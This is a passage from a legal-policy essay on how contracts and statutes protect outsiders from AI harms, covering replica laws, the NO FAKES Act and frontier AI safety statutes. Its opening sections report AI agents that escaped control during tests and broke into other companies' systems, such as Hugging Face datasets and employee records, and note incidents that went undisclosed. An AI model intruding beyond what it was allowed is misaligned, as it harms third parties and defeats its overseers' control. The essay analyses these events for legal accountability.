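Anthropic and Irregular could settle between themselves who should have checked the internet connection and who should bear the cost. The companies whose systems Claude entered had no part in that arrangement. When Anthropic first reported the incidents, it had contacted two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Some people affected by such intrusions are even further from any contract with the developer. OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that in other intrusions the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Such an employee has a contract with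 her employer but not with OpenAI.

Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* cites legal experts who say negligence is the most likely basis for a civil claim. The harmed company would have to show that the AI developer failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on when it happened. Anthropic's four incidents all happened before the Hugging Face attack became public, so Anthropic can argue that it had less warning. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation to find that argument harder to make.

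Proving what went wrong inside a model could be difficult, but a court may not need that proof. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, draws a comparison to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault from the event itself (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). A more serious obstacle may be that American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers. Much of the cost of a hack is purely financial, such as paying specialists to find out what the intruder took.

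Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that someone who owns a tiger is responsible for failing to lock its cage. The law on wild animals is generally stricter and holds the owner liable even if the lock was good. A similar rule for security tests would spare victims from arguing over whether the precautions were adequate and give developers a reason to find out which precautions work.

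The hacking statutes fit these cases awkwardly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats whether a company could face liability under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent as an open question. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same to Hugging Face, it would likely be a crime under the Act. Prosecutors seem unlikely to test the point soon. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

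California law is more promising for victims. Since January 2026, a developer sued there over harm caused by its AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI gained access "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, since the agents hacked Hugging Face and not LASST.

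### Suing on someone else's contract

A person whose likeness has been cloned might claim to be an intended third-party beneficiary of OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers from reproducing anyone's likeness without express consent. She could argue that this clause exists mainly to protect people like her, while OpenAI might reply that it exists to protect the company from lawsuits.

Even if she wins that argument, she has a claim only against the user, who made the promise. If he is a fraudster nobody can find, the claim is worthless. To sue the provider as a beneficiary, she needs a promise from the provider, and acceptable use policies contain few of these. A right to close an account does not oblige the provider to close it, so a provider that ignores a complaint may not have broken any contract.

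She would have a better case if the provider had promised a business customer that it would block unauthorised clones. But commercial contracts often state that only the parties can enforce them, and courts usually respect such clauses. A provider could just as easily give anyone whose voice a customer clones without consent the right to enforce the terms, but that clause would expose the provider to claims from strangers and earn it nothing unless customers were willing to pay for it.

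Contracts can protect outsiders who have no right to enforce them. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic set requirements that its testing partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. Outsiders will be safer if the partners comply, but only Anthropic can complain if one doesn't. It has a strong reason to do so while the incidents are still in the news.

### When a company breaks a promise to the public

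Consumer protection statutes let officials act on a promise a company made to no one in particular. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Eight more states filed separate lawsuits in October (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). These cases mostly concern the chatbot's effect on its users, who do have a contract with OpenAI. California's November suit goes further because it concerns a test that harmed people who had no such contract.

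The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, despite its public assurances about testing. No outsider could have sued OpenAI for breaking an internal policy, but the state can use such a breach as evidence that the public assurances were misleading. The state also alleges a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on any promise. It objects in the complaint that other computer users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

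An attorney general can demand information that a victim would struggle to get. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have affected only OpenAI's own systems, but a company cannot sue over an intrusion it does not know about.

Such a suit may do little to compensate the outsiders. California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Either way, the penalties would go to public funds. Restitution would go to OpenAI's customers, because it returns money to the people who paid it. Hugging Face would benefit mainly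 from an order making OpenAI test its models more safely.

Private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, must generally show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law for an injunction, arguing that none of the companies can reliably control its systems. If the nonprofits cannot show such a loss, their case could fail before any judge considers how the companies run their tests.

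Public enforcement also depends on what elected officials choose to pursue, and they can demand much more than a remedy for broken promises. Some of the October lawsuits seek to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values. That is a major policy decision to settle through a consumer protection case. A settlement between the states and OpenAI would be another negotiated agreement, although a court could enforce it.

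### A replica that changes hands

The actors' 2026 agreement extends a contract in a more inventive way. Suppose a studio sells an actor's digital replica to a small effects company, which puts it in a film without asking her. The effects company never promised her anything, so under ordinary contract rules she has no claim against it. Under the agreement's clause, as the Association of Talent Agents summarises it, the studio stays responsible for the replica unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. So either the studio pays for the breach, or the union can take the buyer to arbitration.

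A flow-down clause only makes a customer promise to behave. This clause also makes the seller pay if the buyer misbehaves, much as liability did for the provider in the invented example. The studio therefore has a reason to choose its buyers carefully, and it knows far more about them than the actor does. A company that sells voice models could accept a similar duty, but someone with the union's bargaining power would have to insist on it.

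The protection depends on whether whoever is responsible can pay. If the studio sells the replica without the union's approval and then goes bankrupt, the actor has a claim against an insolvent company and no contract with the new owner. If the union approves the buyer, the studio is no longer responsible, so the union has to judge within 21 days whether a company it may never have dealt with will still be solvent years later.

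The clause also does not bind a thief, or a stranger who builds a new replica from the finished film. If someone steals the replica even though the studio took reasonable care of it, the actor probably has no contract claim against anybody. The clause protects only performers the agreement covers, so it does not apply to a transfer of the 86th extra's scan.

### Should courts police the terms?

Some scholars want judges to consider the public when deciding whether to enforce private terms, since those terms can affect so many outsiders. Hoffman and Hwang (2021), in *The Social Cost of Contract*, argue that every contract involves the public. They identify three ways the law can deal with a contract's social costs: limiting what people may bargain over, regulating the parties, or having judges weigh the costs afterwards. The third is, they say, the least known and most unsettled. They developed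 the argument around contracts that would have been dangerous to perform during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A review on the law site Jotwell adds an older justification, from the philosopher Morris Cohen in 1933. When a court enforces a contract, it uses the state's power for one party against the other, so the state can reasonably ask what that power is used for.

Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, applies this thinking to online platforms in *The New Social Contracts* (Woods, 2024). He argues that terms of service have become something like public law for the internet. Meta alone has contracts with more than 80% of Americans. Its terms and those of a few other companies largely determine what people may say online, and courts have held that users gave up constitutional privacy rights in their stored files by accepting such terms. Woods thinks the many scholars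 who worry that nobody reads the terms are focused on the wrong problem, because most users would accept them even if they read them, and the harm appears only when millions of people do.

Woods would use the public policy doctrine, which lets a court refuse to enforce an agreement that conflicts with a state's laws and policies. No single user has the incentive or the legal standing to sue on behalf of society, so he suggests that state attorneys general sue instead. He calls this an "ugly, second-best solution" and prefers it only because he expects little from Congress.

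He acknowledges the difficulties. The doctrine is notoriously unpredictable, and it requires unelected judges to overrule a bargain that both sides accepted. Courts in different states could also reach different conclusions about the same worldwide terms. The First Amendment also limits how far any branch of government can interfere with a platform's rules on speech.

The doctrine is also of limited use to people harmed by AI because it works by striking terms out. If a developer paid a company to keep quiet about an intrusion and then tried to stop it from warning other victims, a judge could refuse to enforce the promise because the public has an obvious interest in the warning. But the provider never promised to check for the cloned person's consent, and a court cannot create that promise by deleting other terms. Refusing to enforce the contract also would not make the provider close an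 account, since it can leave the account open without a court's help.

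## Whether contracts lead to statutes or delay them

People whom no contract protects depend largely on legislatures, and contracts may affect whether legislatures act. An agreement can encourage a statute by providing wording that the industry already accepts and a union will campaign for. It can also delay one by satisfying the people with the most influence, who then have less reason to campaign for anyone else. Digital replicas are the best case for comparing these possibilities, because several states have legislated on them after unions and studios bargained over them.

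### The order of events

| Date | Contracts | Statutes and bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | | New York protects dead performers, and Louisiana living ones, against some replicas |
| October 2023 | | Senators publish the first draft of the NO FAKES Act |
| December 2023 | Actors ratify their first detailed replica terms | |
| March 2024 | | Tennessee enacts the ELVIS Act |
| April 2024 | SAG-AFTRA agrees on AI terms with the major record labels | |
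| September 2024 | | California enacts AB 2602 and AB 1836 |
| April 2025 | Advertisers agree to pay a fee for some synthetic performers | |
| December 2025 | | New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers |
| September 2026 | | California enacts a similar disclosure law |

In film, the contract mostly came first. Actors ratified their agreement on December 5, 2023, with 78.33% of the vote, according to DLA Piper (2023), and California's bill on replica contracts appeared ten weeks later. In music, Tennessee's statute came a few weeks before the union's deal with the labels. Senators also published the first draft of the federal bill before the actors had an agreement, while they were still on strike. The strike had drawn attention to replicas before there was any agreement for legislators to copy, so the dates alone cannot show that the contract caused the statutes.

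### From the actors' agreement to AB 2602

AB 2602 makes some contract terms on replicas unenforceable in California. The governor signed it on September 17, 2024, and it covers replica performances recorded from January 1, 2025. Its wording is better evidence of the contract's influence than its date. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2602 Compare Versions* (2024), is close in places to the agreement that SAG-AFTRA had signed with the studios:

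| | Actors' agreement, 2023 | AB 2602, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Description needed | "a reasonably specific description of the intended use" | "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses" |
| Main exception | Material that "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Uses consistent with the contract and with "the fundamental character of the photography or soundtrack as recorded or performed" |
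| Signature | Consent "separately signed or initialed" | Terms "signed or initialed", if the person relies on a lawyer |
| Who benefits | Performers the agreement covers | Anyone who provides personal or professional services |
| Minimum pay | Yes, for many uses | None |

SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, which in California usually means that an outside group proposed and helped draft it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as "building off the negotiated settlement of the strikes". Under an earlier draft, the test was whether a clause would "clearly define and detail all of the proposed" uses. By June 10, legislators had replaced those words with the contract's phrase, as the amended version in LegiPlex shows.

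This is strong evidence that the contract shaped the statute, but the borrowed phrase was probably the weaker one. A studio has more room to be vague when its description only has to be reasonably specific than when it must detail every proposed use. Legislators knew that both sides in Hollywood could accept the phrase, but no arbitrator had publicly interpreted it, so they did not know what it would mean in a dispute.

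California seems to have taken its definition of a replica from a federal bill that senators introduced in July. The test in the June draft was whether a layperson could readily tell the copy from the real person. The final version instead refers to a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation", nearly the same words as the federal bill. This definition does not depend on how a replica is made, so California avoided the gap in the 2023 agreement for replicas made without a scan, which the union and the studios did not close until 2026.

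AB 2602 makes a clause unenforceable only if three conditions are met. First, the clause lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Second, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description, and the exception to that requirement does not apply. Third, the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

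Suppose the extra from 2023 had signed her release in 2025, without a lawyer or a union. If the release allowed "any use in any future production", the studio could not rely on it to put a replica of her in a later film. But if it named three films and described the crowd scenes in each, it would probably be valid, even if the studio paid her nothing more and asked her to sign on the morning of the shoot. The union's agreement would have required the studio to ask for her consent later and pay her at least an extra's daily minimum.

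If AB 2602 makes the clause unenforceable, the studio loses its best defence, but the extra gains no new right to sue. She would still need another claim, such as the right of publicity, and California's main statute on that right concerns merchandise and advertising, so it may not cover her case.

The union route also has a weakness, because a vague clause remains enforceable under AB 2602 if the union's agreement "expressly addresses uses of digital replicas", whatever the agreement says about them. Skadden's *California Enacts Host of AI-Related Bills Designed to Protect Individuals* (2024) gives as an example the SAG-AFTRA agreement, whose terms are fairly strong. A weaker union could accept one sentence letting employers use replicas as they please, and the statute would apparently treat its members as protected.

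AB 2602 met little resistance. The state assembly passed it 62–0, and the committee received no timely opposition. Existing SAG-AFTRA contracts may explain this. Studios with such a contract, which were the companies best placed to fight the bill, already had to describe most uses of a replica. The bill therefore added little to their obligations and put some pressure on competitors who had not signed.

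### Reaching people who never signed

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security, took effect in July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it, and lets a record label sue on behalf of an artist signed exclusively to it. It also applies to people who supply a tool whose primary purpose is to copy voices or likenesses without permission. A contract between an artist and her label cannot bind those suppliers, because they never signed it. The act probably would not cover a general-purpose voice generator, even if some customers misused it.

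California's AB 1836, enacted alongside AB 2602, prohibits unauthorised replicas of dead personalities in films, programmes and sound recordings. Their heirs can recover at least $10,000, and the protection lasts 70 years after death. AB 1836 also binds producers who never signed with the union, unlike the consent rule for dead actors in the union's agreement.

New York passed a law much like AB 2602, and both took effect on the same day in January 2025. Since June 9, 2026 (a date Tech Jacks Solutions also gives), a later New York law has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers they know they have used. That law's definition of a synthetic performer resembles the one in the actors' 2023 contract. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

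California followed in September 2026 with a disclosure law that SAG-AFTRA backed, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. These laws apply even to advertisers who avoid the union, but they help actors less directly than the fee in the union's commercials contract. Viewers learn that a performer is synthetic, but actors benefit only if embarrassment persuades the advertiser to hire them instead. At New York's rates, a large advertiser could also treat the first fine as a minor expense.

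In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against realistic digital imitations to the country's copyright act. The proposal covered everyone, not only performers, so people would not need a union, fame or a contract to object to a deepfake of themselves. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

### What the NO FAKES Act would change

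The NO FAKES Act would give every American a federal right over replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors have put forward four versions in about three years, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* recounts. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest version by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The sponsors can still seek a full vote, but the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January.

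The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let people license their replicas but not sell the right outright while alive. A living adult would have to sign the licence herself, and it could last no more than ten years. It would also need "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses", a phrase that had by then also appeared in the union's 2025 commercials contract, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes. A child's licence could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval.

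None of these conditions would apply to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses replicas. The exemption lets unions and employers write rules suited to their work, but the bill does not require those rules to be as good as the ones they replace, so union members could have less protection on some points. The 2023 actors' agreement, for example, puts no ten-year limit on consent, which can continue after death. Someone without a union would get the ten-year limit from the statute, but actors would have it only if their union negotiated it.

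Where a licence or contract covers the use of a replica, the bill would also impose liability only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. A studio with a valid perpetual release from 2023 could therefore keep relying on it, which gives anyone collecting broad releases a reason to get them signed before the bill becomes law. Under a new licence, a film already made with the replica could stay in circulation after the licence expired, which avoids pulling finished work from cinemas.

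The bill would be more useful against strangers. The person depicted could seek an injunction, plus damages of at least $5,000 per work from an individual or $25,000 from a company that is not an online service. She could also have a platform remove the replica and ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the violation, or should have, compared with the one-year limit in New York that hindered the two voice actors who sued Lovo.

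An extra might gain much less from the bill than a star. It exempts uses that are "fleeting or negligible", which could describe a face at the back of a stadium. A late amendment protects anyone whose replica resembles a real person by pure coincidence, if that person has no public recognition or her likeness has no commercial value. A studio that generated a crowd and accidentally produced an extra's face would probably owe her nothing.

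The bill would preempt, or override, state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. California's 2024 laws took effect a day earlier, so they would survive. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, confirms that the ELVIS Act would too. States could still write new rules on sexual and election-related replicas. The advertising disclosure laws are newer, but the preemption clause probably does not reach them because they concern performers who are not recognisable as real people. States would have more trouble extending replica rights in dramas or songs after 2025.

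### Who supports the bill and who opposes it

The NO FAKES bill's supporters include both sides of several contracts. SAG-AFTRA, Disney, the Motion Picture Association, Universal, Warner Music and OpenAI endorsed it, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). SAG-AFTRA also organised an open letter that had drawn more than 16,000 signatures by mid-June (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026).

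Some of these companies would give up little by supporting the bill. Studios and labels would keep the terms they have negotiated, and labels would gain the power to sue over replicas of their artists. General-purpose AI tools would be safe from liability unless they were mainly designed, useful or marketed for making unauthorised replicas of particular people.

Most opponents object on free speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, organised against the bill. EFF's *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute among the groups that signed a letter with EFF. Inserra (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar case in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*. At the committee vote, Cruz and two other Republican senators raised First Amendment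 concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

Their concern is partly about incentives. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, points out that a platform could owe up to $750,000 per work if it failed to follow the takedown rules, compared with $25,000 if it made a good-faith effort. A platform that receives a complaint about a satirical video would therefore have good reason to remove it before assessing the complaint. The bill exempts satire and penalises knowingly false complaints, but the platform may not want to rely on its own reading of the exemption.

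NetChoice also complains that the bill would not create a true national standard. Because the older state laws would survive, a company would have to comply with both the federal rules and Tennessee's.

Another objection is that the bill could harm the people it is meant to help. In a letter on the previous version, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups warned that a licensable replica right could promote "unfair exploitation of performers and regular people of all ages" (CDT, 2025). Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Public Knowledge has a related concern about click-wrap contracts, which people accept by clicking a button. A photo app could clearly describe how it intends to use a replica of a user's face, ask her to click, and claim a ten-year licence to the replica.

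The bill would give the user a valuable right but let her sign it away in a form she has not read. Requiring a signature may not prevent this, because American law generally accepts electronic signatures. Most performers in a union would have someone to read the form for them, but everyone else would depend on the description being specific enough to alarm them.

### Statutes for frontier developers

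Less of the law on frontier AI has come from contracts. Customers can bargain over service, data and liability, but a bank that buys access to a model has little reason to pay for a public report on the developer's internal tests. Three states now require developers to provide such information even if no customer asks for it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally demanding models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

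The statute also overrides some private contracts. A developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. No customer contract could give those employees this protection, and the employer that wrote the agreement would be unlikely to offer it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

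Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also effective at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and a developer cannot withdraw from them when the results become awkward, as it can from a voluntary testing agreement.

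These laws still leave developers a good deal of discretion. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Several of the law's categories of critical incident require a death or injury, so a break-in by an AI agent that exposed only customer data might not have to be reported, even though the victims would want to know. An incident clause in a business contract could be broader, but it would normally entitle only the customer to a warning.

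### Did private rules help or hinder?

The case that private rules help legislation is strong on consent to replicas. SAG-AFTRA won a consent rule by contract, took the wording to the California legislature and sponsored the bill. After its own members had protection, it also backed the advertising law and the NO FAKES Act. This is fairly direct evidence against the fear that winning a good contract makes a group stop seeking legislation.

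The actors' agreement has detailed rules on pay for the days of work a replica saves, but neither AB 2602 nor the NO FAKES Act sets a minimum payment for anyone. People outside the union got the part of the contract that cost employers least. This may simply be because legislatures seldom set prices for using a property right. But the union, which knew most about pricing replica work, also had less need for a statutory minimum because it had already negotiated its own rates.

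Something similar happened in frontier AI, with voluntary safety frameworks in place of a contract. SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, as several already did. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. A requirement is easier to defend when companies have shown they can meet it, although they may also have set the standard at a level that suits them.

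Other direct evidence suggests that contracts can delay statutes. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to the governor suggesting that the state treat a frontier AI developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the US government. The company had a reasonable concern about duplicated rules, but its proposal would have let an agreement it could negotiate, and perhaps leave, replace binding state duties. Meta had earlier cited its own acceptable use policy when a federal agency asked about the risks of open models.

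EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) makes a comparable argument against the NO FAKES Act, which it says would add censorship on top of "already existing legal and voluntary takedown systems". EFF has no commercial product to protect here and is mainly concerned with speech, so its argument shows that people who had no part in making a private arrangement can still cite it as a reason not to legislate.

### Federal preemption

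Attempts to override state AI laws show most clearly how legislators treat well-organised groups. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, then negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI companies too heavily.

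Tennessee's musicians might have kept the ELVIS Act under that deal, while a job applicant in another state could have lost a law against biased hiring software. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The episode supports part of the pessimistic reading, since the negotiators did try to satisfy an organised industry separately, but it also shows that such attempts can fail. The musicians' influence did not come mainly from a contract, because Tennessee had already given them a statute to defend.

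In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so broad preemption still depends on Congress or the courts.

The NO FAKES Act has since become part of this bargaining. Shortly before the committee vote in June 2026, Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator was leading talks with the White House on "an AI preemption package" that would include the bill and protections for children, according to ArcaMax. The preemption would cover only certain subjects. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) says the White House's legislative framework for AI also supports the bill.

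Such a package could give performers the federal right they have sought since 2023 and stop states from legislating on other uses of AI. Whether that would be a good trade depends on which subjects states could no longer legislate on. If the package blocked state rules on frontier safety without setting federal ones, California, New York and Illinois could lose their reporting and audit requirements. The public would then depend again on what developers chose to publish, although SAG-AFTRA's members would still have their contract.
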